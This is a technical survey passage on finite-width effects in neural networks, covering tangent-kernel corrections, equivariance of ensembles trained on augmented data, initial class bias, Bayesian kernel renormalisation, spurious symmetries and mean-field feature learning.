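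In a two-layer linear network with unstructured data, P training examples add variance of order P/n to the squared training error. The first-order theory therefore breaks down once there are about as many training examples as neurons, as is usual in practice.

### The part that averaging does not remove

Averaging the predictions of several networks of width n reduces the 1/√n differences between them, but it leaves the 1/n correction to the mean. Bordelon and Pehlevan found this correction in six-layer convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. They averaged eight networks at each width, and the averages of narrow networks still learned more slowly than those of wide ones. The fitted rate of learning fell linearly in 1/n for wide networks and deviated from the line below a width of about 100. They attribute the slowdown to a change in the average tangent kernel.

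Guillen, Misof and Gerken (2025), in *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams*, compute this kind of correction for untrained networks. Feynman diagrams are drawings that physicists use to keep track of the terms in an expansion. In this paper, a line stands for an output or for a fluctuation of the tangent kernel, a vertex where lines meet contributes a power of 1/n, and a blob stands for a Gaussian average over one layer. Fixed rules turn each drawing into a formula, and the sum of the formulas for all permitted drawings is the correction.

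Five diagrams give the 1/n correction to the average tangent kernel in a given layer. Two carry forward the corrections to the mean ordinary and tangent kernels from the previous layer. The other three come from fluctuations in the previous layer, both those of the empirical kernel and the joint fluctuations of the outputs and tangent kernel. A network with one hidden layer has no such correction because its tangent kernel is an average over independent neurons.

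They tested the result on networks with GeLU activation, a smooth relative of the ReLU. For a pair of different inputs at the fourth layer, the corrected formula agreed closely with averages over 100,000 sampled networks at widths of about 20 and above. For the ReLU, Guillen and colleagues prove that the average of Θ̂(x, x) has no finite-width correction at any depth. With the normalised ReLU and |x|² = d, this average equals L + 1 at every width, where L is the number of hidden layers. The average for two different inputs does have a correction. If the first-layer weights are Gaussian, the correction depends only on the lengths of the inputs and the angle between them, so it changes the kernel without breaking the rotation symmetry.

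Guillen and colleagues also prove that when weights are initialized at the infinite-width edge of chaos, no cumulant involving the tangent kernel grows or shrinks exponentially with depth, at any order in 1/n. Caesar's shifted edge of chaos is consistent with this result because it describes typical networks rather than averages over networks.

### Ensembles trained on transformed data

Suppose a task has a symmetry, such as an image keeping its correct class when rotated by 90 degrees. One can build the symmetry into the architecture or add the rotated copies of every image to the training data (data augmentation). A single network trained on augmented data usually learns the symmetry only approximately, and mostly for inputs similar to its training data.

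Gerken and Kessel (2024), in *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles*, prove that the average over infinitely many infinitely wide networks is exactly equivariant, at every moment of training and for every input, even one unlike anything in the data. They assume squared loss and full augmentation, with all transformed copies from a finite group of transformations. The proof starts from the formula for an infinitely wide network after training time t. With X for the training inputs and Y for their targets, it is

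f_t(x) = f_0(x) + Θ(x, X) Θ⁻¹ (1 − e^(−ηΘt)) (Y − f_0(X)),

where Θ without arguments is the matrix of tangent kernel values between training inputs. The initial function f_0 differs from network to network and averages to zero. The average prediction is therefore

μ_t(x) = Θ(x, X) Θ⁻¹ (1 − e^(−ηΘt)) Y.

Θ does not change when both of its inputs rotate, so Θ(Rx, X) = Θ(x, R⁻¹X) for a rotation R. The augmented data contain every rotated copy, so R⁻¹X is the same list of inputs in a different order. This reordering leaves the matrix Θ(X, X) unchanged because Θ is rotation-invariant, and it leaves Y unchanged because an image and its rotated copies have the same target. Hence μ_t(Rx) = μ_t(x). A single network's output still contains the terms with f_0, so it does not become symmetric even at infinite width.

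In one experiment, Gerken and Kessel trained fully connected networks to predict the energy of the Ising model, a simple model of magnetism, on a 5 × 5 grid of spins. Rotating the grid by 90 degrees leaves the energy unchanged. The ensembles contained 100 to 10,000 networks, with widths of 512, 1,024 and 2,048. On inputs far outside the training data, the predictions of single networks varied under rotation by 82% of a typical energy, while those of large ensembles of wide networks varied by about 0.8%. Averaging 10,000 independent deviations, as in the largest ensembles, reduces their typical size by a factor of √10,000 = 100. Sampling error alone would therefore explain the remaining 0.8%, so the result gives no sign that finite width breaks the symmetry of the mean.

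Much smaller ensembles also help. Gerken and Kessel trained convolutional networks on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and tested them on handwritten digits. They counted how many rotated versions of a digit received the same class as the original.

| Rotations in the group | Single networks | Ensemble of 100 | Equivariant architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.41 | 3.85 | 4 |
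| 8 | 6.73 | 7.72 | 7.71 |
| 16 | 12.77 | 15.24 | 15.08 |

The equivariant architecture is not perfectly equivariant for 8 and 16 rotations because turning a pixel image by 45 degrees requires interpolation. The theory also gives the ensemble size needed. If predictions have standard deviation 1 across networks, the average of 485 networks is within 0.1 of the true mean with probability at least 95%.

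Gerken and Kessel left the finite-width case open, and Nordenfors and Flinth (2024), in *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation*, proved it without the tangent kernel. Their argument is the absorption argument for untrained networks, carried through training:

- Transforming the input has the same effect on the output as transforming the weights.
- On augmented data, a set of weights and its transformed version have the same loss. Gradient descent from the transformed weights therefore follows the transformed path.
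- If the initial weights have a symmetric distribution, the trained weights have one too, and the average prediction is equivariant.

The proof holds for any width, for continuous groups such as all rotations, and for stochastic gradient descent on a small random batch of randomly transformed examples at each step. It requires that the transformation leave the distribution of initial weights unchanged and turn any weights the architecture allows into weights it also allows. For a fully connected network and 90-degree rotations of an image, independent and identically distributed first-layer weights are enough, because such a rotation only reorders the pixels.

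To test these conditions, Nordenfors and Flinth trained three ensembles of 1,000 small convolutional networks on randomly rotated MNIST digits. The first used filters whose shape stays the same under a 90-degree turn. The second used an asymmetric filter shape but initialized the weights causing the asymmetry to zero, so only the architecture violated the conditions. In the third, both the architecture and the initial distribution violated them. The table gives the average number of an image's four rotations that received the same predicted class, and the divergence between the predicted probabilities for rotated and unrotated images, which is zero for a perfectly invariant model.

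| Ensemble | Same class, MNIST | Same class, CIFAR-10 | Divergence, MNIST | Divergence, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric filters | 3.97 | 3.89 | 0.004 | 0.03 |
| Asymmetric filters, symmetric start | 3.96 | 3.82 | 0.013 | 0.11 |
| Asymmetric filters, asymmetric start | 3.91 | 3.66 | 0.05 | 0.5 |

The ordering fits the theorem, but the theorem does not explain why all three ensembles come close to invariance. The remaining asymmetry of the first ensemble is mostly sampling error. Before training, the divergence shrank as the ensemble grew from 10 to 1,000 members, but the number of matching classes did not increase. This is expected, because averaging M untrained networks in the Gaussian limit gives another draw from the same Gaussian process, scaled down by a factor of √M, so the pattern of signs in the outputs is no more symmetric than before.

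The mean is therefore equivariant because the initial distribution is symmetric, not because the width is infinite. In the infinite-width limit, we also have explicit formulas for the mean and the spread, and we can identify what the ensemble converges to. According to *Equivariant Neural Tangent Kernels* (2024), the average of ordinary networks trained on augmented data equals, in this limit, the average of networks with the symmetry built into their convolutions.

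The two theorems differ for symmetries that hold only in the limit. Suppose that the targets are vectors that rotate when the input rotates, and that the last-layer weights start at +1 or −1. In the limit the kernels are symmetric under rotations of the outputs, so the argument of Gerken and Kessel still applies. At finite width the initial distribution lacks this symmetry, so the proof of Nordenfors and Flinth does not apply, and the mean can deviate from equivariance by order 1/n. Adding members to the ensemble does not remove this deviation, and sampling error of order 1/√M hides it until M reaches the order of n².

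Under mean-field scaling, the initial function shrinks with width, and in the infinite-width limit every network makes the same predictions as the ensemble mean. A single very wide network trained on augmented data is therefore nearly equivariant, with deviations of order 1/√n.

### Untrained networks that prefer a class

A single network can also differ from the average over networks in classification, where the difference has little to do with width. If an untrained network has one output for each of two classes and assigns every input to the class with the larger output, swapping the outputs is an exact symmetry of the distribution over networks, so each class receives half of the inputs on average. *Initial Guessing Bias* (Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi, 2023) showed that a single network nevertheless often assigns most inputs to one class. The paper tested two untrained convolutional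 networks on photographs of cats and dogs. The one with tanh activation and average pooling usually divided the pictures about equally. The one with ReLU activation and max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each group of neurons, usually put nearly all of them in one class.

The cause is that a ReLU neuron never has a negative activation. Let the inputs be random vectors with many independent standard normal coordinates, and use one hidden layer with the normalised ReLU. Over the inputs, each neuron's activation averages 1/√π, about 0.56. The output for class c therefore has the average

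μ_c = (1/√π) · (1/√n) Σ W_cj, with the sum over j = 1, …, n,

which is a fixed number for one network and has variance 1/π across networks. Around this average the output varies from input to input with variance 1 − 1/π. The ratio of the two variances is

γ_bias = (1/π)/(1 − 1/π) = 1/(π − 1) ≈ 0.47.

If the ratio is large, the two outputs are centred at different values and rarely change order, so the network assigns nearly every input to the same class. The number 1/π is also the kernel value for two orthogonal inputs, and random high-dimensional inputs are nearly orthogonal. More generally, if the outputs at two unrelated inputs have correlation ρ, the ratio is ρ/(1 − ρ). The ReLU recursion raises ρ with depth, which gives the following values in the Gaussian limit.

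| Hidden layers | Correlation ρ | Ratio | Networks that put over 90% of inputs in one class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 6% |
| 3 | 0.60 | 1.5 | 30% |
| 10 | 0.87 | 6.8 | 62% |

Francazi and colleagues prove that the ratio grows without limit as depth increases, as max pooling covers larger groups, or as the average input moves away from zero. They also prove that a network with one hidden layer has no such bias if and only if its activations average to zero over the inputs. Subtracting a suitable constant from the ReLU therefore removes the bias.

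These results hold in the limit of infinitely many neurons, so finite width does not cause them. With one hidden layer, the kernel is the same at every width, so both variances have the same average at every width. Finite width adds a fluctuation of order 1/√n. The variance of an output over the inputs depends on (1/n) Σ W_cj², which has a relative standard deviation of √(2/n), or 14% at n = 100. A network with an odd activation function, such as tanh, and no biases satisfies f(−x) = −f(x). If the inputs x and −x are equally likely, it assigns half of the inputs to each class at any width, for every draw of the weights.

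Other parts of the architecture can remove the preference or strengthen it. Francazi, Lucchi and colleagues (2025), in *Where You Place the Norm Matters*, studied normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside a network. Normalising after the ReLU produced networks that divided the inputs almost equally. Normalising before it often left a strong preference for one class, and the preferred class varied from one draw to the next.

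The initial preference for one class limits accuracy until training removes it. With two equally common classes, a network that puts 90% of the inputs in one class can classify at most 60% of them correctly. How fast the preference disappears depends on the loss. *Effects of Initialization Biases on Deep Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2025) reports that cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, reduces it quickly. A loss that gives too little signal for classes with low predicted probability lets the initially favoured class dominate.

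## Finite width and symmetry after training

Training on data changes a network's distribution over functions. In Bayesian inference, the new distribution is the posterior, which is the prior probability of each function multiplied by the likelihood of the data under that function, then normalized. Gradient descent with weight decay and the right amount of random noise in each step also samples from this posterior if it runs for long enough. Naveh, Ben-David, Sompolinsky and Ringel used this connection in 2020 to compute 1/n corrections to the predictions of networks trained with noisy gradients.

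After training, an exact symmetry of the prior relates the posteriors for different targets. Suppose the prior is symmetric under rotations of the outputs and the likelihood depends only on the distance between outputs and targets. The posterior for one set of targets is not symmetric, because it is centred near those targets. But rotating all the targets rotates the whole posterior by the same amount, so the network learns equally well from both versions. If the prior has the symmetry only in the infinite-width limit, this is guaranteed only in that limit. With ±1 output weights, for example, a finite network learns slightly differently from targets along an output axis than from targets along a diagonal.

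### How data shift the hidden kernel

For a fixed hidden layer and Gaussian output weights, the outputs are Gaussian with the layer's empirical kernel K̂ as covariance. Some hidden layers therefore make the observed targets more likely than others do, and the posterior gives those layers more weight. In the Gaussian limit, every hidden layer has the same kernel K, so the targets are equally likely under all of them and training does not change the kernel.

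The sign network shows what happens at finite width. Take two training inputs at right angles, with targets y₁ and y₂ and no noise. Before training, K̂(x₁, x₂) averages 0 over networks and has standard deviation 1/√n. A hidden layer with a positive K̂(x₁, x₂) makes outputs of the same sign more likely, and reweighting the hidden layers accordingly gives, to leading order,

average of K̂(x₁, x₂) after training = y₁y₂/n.

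With n = 100 and both targets equal to 1, the average similarity of the two inputs rises from 0 to 0.01. With targets 1 and −1 it falls to −0.01. The shift is a tenth of the random variation between networks, but the targets determine its direction.

Zavatone-Veth, Canatar and colleagues (2021), in *Asymptotics of representation learning in finite Bayesian neural networks*, give a general formula. It applies to any quantity O that depends only on the hidden layers, such as an entry of the empirical kernel. Let Y be the table of targets, with one row per training input and one column per output, and let Γ = K + σ²I, where σ² is the noise variance. Then

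average of O after training ≈ E[O] + ½ Σ M_ij Cov(O, K̂_ij), with M = Γ⁻¹YYᵀΓ⁻¹ − DΓ⁻¹.

The sum runs over all pairs of training inputs, and the covariance is the one before training. The formula follows because reweighting a distribution shifts the average of O, to first order, by the covariance of O with the logarithm of the weight. Here the weight is the Gaussian likelihood of the targets, and ½M is the derivative of its logarithm with respect to K̂.

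The architecture enters only through K, E[O] and the covariances, which are of order 1/n in fully connected networks. The targets enter only through YYᵀ, which measures how similar the targets are for each pair of inputs. This follows from the output symmetry, because rotating all targets leaves YYᵀ unchanged. The factor D appears because more outputs provide more evidence about the hidden layer. If D grows in proportion to n, the usual Gaussian limit no longer applies.

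When the noise is small and K is invertible, M is approximately K⁻¹(YYᵀ − DK)K⁻¹, so the shift depends on how the similarities between targets differ from those in the kernel. When the noise is large, the leading term of M is of order 1/σ² and doesn't depend on the targets, which enter only at order 1/σ⁴.

For one ReLU output with an observed value y at a single input, the formula gives an average V of 1 + (5/(2n))(y² − 1). At n = 100 and y = 3 this is 1.2, as in the earlier example of two outputs of one network, because observing an output and training on it are the same operation here.

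Deep linear networks give the simplest picture. If G is the matrix of x·x′/d for the training inputs and there is no noise, the average kernel after ℓ hidden layers is

G + (ℓ/n)(YYᵀ − DG),

provided G is invertible. The kernel moves from the similarities of the inputs towards those of the targets, and it moves further in later layers. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues checked their theory on linear networks with two hidden layers trained on 5,000 handwritten digits. The measured shift fell as 1/n, and it was twice as large in the second layer as in the first. For deep nonlinear networks the agreement was only qualitative. They call the general formula a conjecture, because they did not prove that the expansion behind it is well behaved.

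### When there is as much data as width

The shift for one pair of inputs is of order 1/n, but a training set has many pairs. In the sign network, take p training inputs at right angles to each other, with targets of +1 or −1. Before training, the kernel has the value 1 in every direction, including that of the target vector. After training it is, to first order,

1 + (p − 1)/n

in the direction of the targets. Ten examples and 100 neurons give 1.09. A hundred examples would double the kernel in that direction, and the first-order expansion is then no longer reliable. The ratio p/n therefore controls the size of the effect, and practical networks often have p much larger than n.

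In *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks*, Baglioni, Keup and colleagues (2026) studied networks whose width n is comparable to the number of training examples p. They sampled the posteriors of fully connected networks with 200 neurons per layer, up to about ten hidden layers and up to 500 training examples. The Gaussian limit predicted the errors poorly, and its predictions got worse as depth and p/n increased. For ReLU networks on random data, the finite-width error crossed the infinite-width prediction at about three hidden layers. No first-order theory could reproduce this crossing, because a first-order correction is proportional to depth times p/n and so can't change sign as depth grows.

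Their own approximation treats the fluctuations of the last hidden kernel as if they came from Gaussian neurons. It accounts for 95% to 99% of the difference between finite and infinite width, but it fails when depth and p/n are both large. At p/n = 2.5 with six or more hidden layers, both training and test error dropped suddenly in some runs, and the drop was sharper in larger networks with the same p/n.

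Under the approximation, finite width multiplies the kernel of a fully connected network with one output by a single number Q. Without noise, the Gaussian process's average prediction is k·K⁻¹t, which stays the same when both k and K are multiplied by Q, so only the spread of the predictions changes. The rescaled kernel also has exactly the same symmetries as the original, so finite width does not adapt the average prediction to any structure that the kernel misses.

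In convolutional networks, by contrast, finite width can change how much different image regions contribute, which changes the average prediction for individual images. However, in two experiments with 500 clothing images, networks with fewer channels fitted the training data better but made larger test errors.

### Breaking a symmetry by hand

Maiti and colleagues used Fashion-MNIST to test whether a symmetry of the starting distribution helps learning, which is a separate question from how strongly finite width breaks that symmetry. Their networks had one hidden layer of 50 ReLU neurons and ten outputs, one per class. They deliberately broke the rotation symmetry of the outputs by giving the last-layer weights of the first k outputs a mean of μ instead of zero, which left the rotation symmetry among the other 10 − k outputs intact. They tried five values of k from 0 to 10 and values of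 μ from 0 to 0.2, with 20 training runs per setting.

With the usual labels, 1 for the correct class and 0 for the other nine, accuracy was highest with full symmetry and fell clearly as k and μ increased.

They then inverted the labels, to 0 for the correct class and 1 for the others, and broke the symmetry in all ten outputs. Accuracy now rose with μ up to about 0.02–0.04, then fell. This optimum is expected because the average activation in these networks is between 0.5 and 1, which makes the average output before training between 25μ and 50μ. That output equals 1, the value of nine of the ten labels, when μ is between 0.02 and 0.04. Breaking the symmetry therefore improved accuracy only when it moved the initial outputs towards the labels, and reduced accuracy when it moved them away.

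This break comes from the non-zero mean of the weights, not from finite width. The non-zero mean shifts the average output directly, by 1 to 2 at μ = 0.04, whereas finite width leaves the average output at zero and changes only the shape of the distribution. If the last-layer weights were uniform instead of Gaussian, the excess kurtosis at n = 50 would differ by 0.07 between an axis and a diagonal. The experiment is evidence that the symmetry of the starting distribution can affect accuracy, but it doesn't measure the size of the 1/n effect. The evidence about symmetry is also limited, because changing μ changes both the symmetry and the distance that training has to cover.

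### Symmetries that hurt

The absorption argument for input rotations extends to training. Xiao and Pennington (2022), in *Synergy and Symmetry in Deep Learning*, prove that applying the same rotation to all training and test inputs does not change the distribution of a fully connected network's predictions, at any width, if its initial weights are Gaussian. Each gradient step preserves the equivalence between rotating the inputs and rotating the first-layer weights. Bayesian conditioning also preserves it, as does weight decay, which depends only on the length of the weight vector.

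This is a handicap for images. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, three colour values for each of 1,024 pixels. A random rotation of this 3,072-dimensional space makes every photograph look like noise, but a fully connected network learns exactly as well from the rotated images as from the originals. It therefore cannot benefit from the fact that neighbouring pixels belong together. Xiao and Pennington call a symmetry spurious when the learning method has it but the data do not.

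The table lists the symmetries derived for CIFAR-10 images. The convolutional networks without pooling give each pixel position its own output weights, while those with pooling average over all positions before applying the output weights.

| Network | Rotations that leave learning unchanged | Continuous parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, any width | all 3,072 numbers together | 4.7 million |
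| Convolutional without pooling, infinite width | the colours of each pixel separately | 3,072 |
| Convolutional without pooling, finite width | the colours of all pixels in the same way | 3 |
| Convolutional with pooling, any width | the colours of all pixels in the same way | 3 |

In experiments with eight hidden layers, accuracy fell steadily as the symmetry group grew. Whether the symmetry came from the network or the data made little difference. A convolutional network with pooling, trained on images whose pixel colours had been rotated separately, performed about as well as a network with this symmetry built in performed on normal images.

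Non-Gaussian first-layer weights reduce the exact symmetry from all rotations to reorderings and sign changes of the 3,072 input values, but replacing Gaussian weights with uniform ones hardly changed the accuracy. Xiao and Pennington take this as a hint that symmetry under reorderings may be about as harmful as symmetry under rotations, and they leave a thorough test to later work.

### A symmetry that finite width breaks to good effect

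The second and third rows of the table describe the same architecture. Its symmetry under separate colour rotations is limit-only, and a simplified network with one hidden layer shows why. Let each filter look at a single pixel, and write x_α for the three colour values of pixel α, with q pixels in all. The output is

f(x) = (1/√(qn)) Σ a_jα φ(w_j·x_α), with the sum over the n filters j and the pixels α.

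The output weights at different pixels are independent, so products of different pixels average to zero and the kernel is

K(x, x′) = (1/q) Σ E[φ(w·x_α) φ(w·x′_α)], with the sum over the pixels α.

The infinite-width kernel compares each pixel of x only with the same pixel of x′. Rotating the colours of pixel α in the same way in every image therefore leaves the kernel unchanged, even if each pixel has its own rotation. The kernel would also be the same if every pixel had its own filters. At finite width, each filter w_j is applied to every pixel, so the contributions of different pixels to K̂ are correlated. These correlations depend on the angle between the colours of two different pixels, and rotating the pixels separately changes that angle. The fourth cumulant therefore lacks the symmetry at order 1/n.

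After training, finite width affects accuracy much more than a 1/n correction to the starting distribution would suggest. On CIFAR-10, the infinite-width network reached 67%, while a finite one trained with a large learning rate and weight decay reached 78%. Accuracy peaked at roughly 64 to 128 channels and fell in wider networks. Xiao and Pennington then rotated the colours of each pixel separately, so that the symmetry that otherwise holds only in the infinite-width limit held in the experiment at every width. The advantage of finite width disappeared, and accuracy rose with width towards 67%.

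With fewer than about 10,000 training images, the finite network was hardly better on normal images than on images with rotated colours, as if it still had the larger symmetry. With more training images, it did better on the normal ones. This suggests that the starting distribution breaks the symmetry only weakly and that training amplifies the break when there is enough data. The paper's explanation is that the output weights learn to imitate pooling. Results also varied between runs, with five 64-channel networks reaching 68%, 78%, 78%, 79% and 79%.

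Jaehoon Lee and co-workers had already seen the decline with width in a large 2020 comparison of finite and infinite networks. They also found that infinite-width kernels outperformed finite fully connected networks but did worse than finite convolutional ones. Symmetry explains much of this pattern, because a fully connected network has the same spurious symmetry at every width, while a convolutional network without pooling loses most of its spurious symmetry at finite width.

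### Learning a symmetry from examples

A network could also learn a useful symmetry from its training data. Ensembles become equivariant if the data contain every transformed copy of every example. Learning the symmetry is harder when the data contain every transformed copy for some classes but not for others. Perin and Deny (2024) study this case with rotated MNIST digits in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*. They trained on nine digits in eight orientations each, and on the tenth digit in every orientation except upright. A network that had learned rotation as a general rule would recognise the tenth digit upright.

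All three architectures tested, a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer, classified ordinary test images well but did much worse on the missing orientation. Training for more than 1,000 passes through the data didn't help. Accuracy on the missing orientation improved when the training set contained more angles.

Their explanation uses the infinite-width kernel. Take one digit of each of two classes and rotate both through N angles. Arrange the 2N images in a circle so that the classes alternate, and label them +1 and −1. If the kernel between two images depends only on their distance around the circle, its eigenvectors are waves on the circle, and the labels are the fastest possible wave. Leave out one image and predict it from the others. The error is then

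(1/λ_N) / (average of 1/λ over all waves),

where λ_N is the eigenvalue of the fastest wave. An error above 1 puts the prediction on the wrong side of zero.

The kernels of ordinary networks give similar values to similar images, so they have little strength in fast waves, which makes λ_N small and the error large. The error shrinks if the two classes are far apart, because this raises λ_N. It also shrinks if the angles are closely spaced, because this adds waves with tiny eigenvalues, which raise the denominator. In both cases the network succeeds by interpolating between nearby images. Nothing in the formula transfers the rotation rule from one class to another.

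Real digits do not alternate evenly around a circle, so Perin and Deny average the kernel matrix to make the formula apply. The result still follows the exact kernel error closely and qualitatively matches trained finite networks, but it fails for convolutional networks that pool over the whole image. Perin and Deny conclude that conventional networks lack a mechanism for learning symmetries that their architecture doesn't contain. The experiments support this for supervised training on rotated digits. The theory assumes a fixed kernel, so it does not settle what networks whose hidden layers adapt strongly can do.

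### Does width or scaling explain learned features?

Researchers disagree about the role of finite width in feature learning, the adaptation of hidden layers to the data. One line of work, which includes *Asymptotics of representation learning in finite Bayesian neural networks*, starts from the fixed kernel of the Gaussian limit and treats 1/n corrections as the first step away from it. Another approach uses mean-field scaling, in which hidden layers adapt even at infinite width. *Statistical physics of deep learning* (2025) lists both as ways to study feature learning. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) says it is now widely accepted that infinite-width networks can learn features.

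The formula for the posterior connects the two routes. Under mean-field scaling, the output of an untrained network has variance K/n, so a target of size 1 lies √n standard deviations from zero. For the sign network, this amounts to multiplying both targets by √n in the standard formula. The shift in the similarity of two inputs then changes from y₁y₂/n to y₁y₂, which does not depend on n. A first-order formula is not accurate for a shift of this size, but it gives the correct scale. The kernel entries still vary between untrained networks by only about 1/√n, but the effect of these fluctuations does not vanish as n grows, because the targets are so improbable under the prior.

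Dmitry Vaintrob and Lauren Greenspan argue in *Mean field sequence* that the Gaussian limit is weak because of how the limit is taken, not because the width is infinite. In their view, correction terms help only where the Gaussian process already performs well. Some problems need exponentially many examples in the Gaussian limit, while small networks trained by gradient descent learn them from far fewer, and corrections don't remove that gap. Vaintrob and Greenspan also discuss modular addition, where the network adds two numbers and outputs the remainder after division by a third. In the known regimes, Gaussian-limit methods only memorise the training examples, while the mean-field solution uses the trigonometric method that trained networks also find.

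Recent comparisons support part of each position. *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks* (2026) trained networks of 64 to 512 neurons on a smooth quadratic function of five variables. Their test errors approached those of the infinite-width kernel as width grew. A fixed kernel does well on this sort of target, and finite width adds little. Vaintrob and Greenspan's argument concerns targets with several dependent steps, for which the starting kernel is a poor guide.

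Baglioni and colleagues suggest that p/n may be a more fundamental quantity than the choice of scaling. They trained ReLU networks with four hidden layers on 1,000 photographs of cars and planes, under both scalings. Mean-field scaling gave clearly better predictions. It also produced strong feature learning, and the last hidden layer represented images of the same class much more similarly than images of different classes. Almost all of the improvement in prediction came from a smaller spread between sampled networks. The error of the average prediction was similar under both scalings, though they note that it may differ on other tasks. Feature learning in the hidden layers therefore does not prove that a network has found a better average function than the fixed kernel would.

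Feature learning does not remove an exact symmetry either. The theorem on input rotations also holds under mean-field scaling, and Xiao and Pennington suggest that this may explain why fully connected networks in the feature-learning regime reached only 61.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

### Polynomial and infinite width

If infinitely wide mean-field networks can learn features, one may worry that they learn too much, with an ability that comes from having infinitely many neurons. Vaintrob and Hänni (2026), in *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks*, prove that they don't. They consider targets on lists of d bits and call a quantity polynomial if it grows no faster than a fixed power of d. For a network of fixed depth under mean-field scaling, three statements are equivalent:

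- The posterior at infinite width learns the target to small error from polynomially many examples.
- The posterior at some polynomial width does so.
- Some network of polynomial width, with weights of polynomial size, computes the target to small error.

Standard scaling has no such equivalence. A parity function indicates whether the number of ones among certain bits is odd. Small networks compute parities easily, but kernel methods need more than polynomially many examples to learn them.

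The proof measures how hard a target is by its prior probability, which is the probability that a random mean-field network of width n comes within error ε of the target. This probability shrinks like exp(−ns), where s is the decay rate per neuron. The three statements hold exactly when s is polynomial in d.

One direction of the proof builds a wide network by copying neurons from a smaller one. If a network with W neurons per layer computes the target, a network with n neurons per layer can compute almost the same function using n/W near-copies of each neuron, because repeating every neuron equally often does not change an average over neurons. Each copy has to match only about d + W numbers, and its other weights remain random, so the penalty per neuron is polynomial in W and d.

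The other direction averages over polynomially many neurons drawn at random from the wide trained network. For a fixed distribution of neurons, the sampling error would shrink as one over the square root of the number drawn. The difficulty is that training has shaped the distribution in a space with 2^d dimensions, one for each possible input. Vaintrob and Hänni show that when s is polynomial, the data shape the distribution in a way that matters along only a small number of directions. They keep the sampled neurons' values in these directions and redraw the rest from the prior. The resulting small network agrees with the infinite one at every input simultaneously.

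The theorem has several assumptions:

- All bit strings are equally likely.
- The activation function is bounded, which excludes the ReLU.
- The learner is the Bayesian posterior, and the theorem does not claim that gradient descent finds it.
- The mean-field limit exists in its standard form, a result that the proof takes from earlier work.

The powers of d grow with depth, so the bounds are useless in practice for deep networks. They also don't cover widths between polynomial and infinite.

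Networks of polynomial width can also differ in ways that matter in practice, since even a width of d¹⁰ is polynomial. According to *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* (2026), the infinitely wide feature-learning limit describes convolutional networks well on simple tasks such as CIFAR-10, but is too optimistic when the total amount of data is large compared with the model. This is compatible with the equivalence theorem, which allows the narrower network to need more data, up to a polynomial factor.

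### Neurons that specialise

The mean-field description treats neurons as interchangeable. Each contributes a share 1/n to an average, and given the network's overall state, its weights are an independent draw from a common distribution. Vaintrob and Greenspan tested this by training a network on a small problem with two inputs, then training 2,048 single neurons separately, each interacting only with the trained network's function. Together these neurons had the same clover-shaped distribution of weights as the original network's neurons, and nearly the same loss.

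Vaintrob expects the description to break down in narrower networks when a single neuron, or a handful, performs a whole task. Such a neuron contributes far more than 1/n, and no average over many similar neurons can replace it. A random sample of neurons would usually miss it. The theorem's bounded activation function helps exclude this case by limiting how much one neuron can contribute for a given output weight. Some trained image classifiers contain neurons that seem to do a specific job alone.

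Specialisation leaves the posterior symmetric under relabelling of the hidden neurons. If neuron 7 specialises in one network, the posterior gives the same probability to the network with neurons 7 and 8 swapped. But the neurons within any one network are no longer alike, so an expansion in 1/n around a state where all neurons are alike cannot describe such a network, no matter how many terms it includes.
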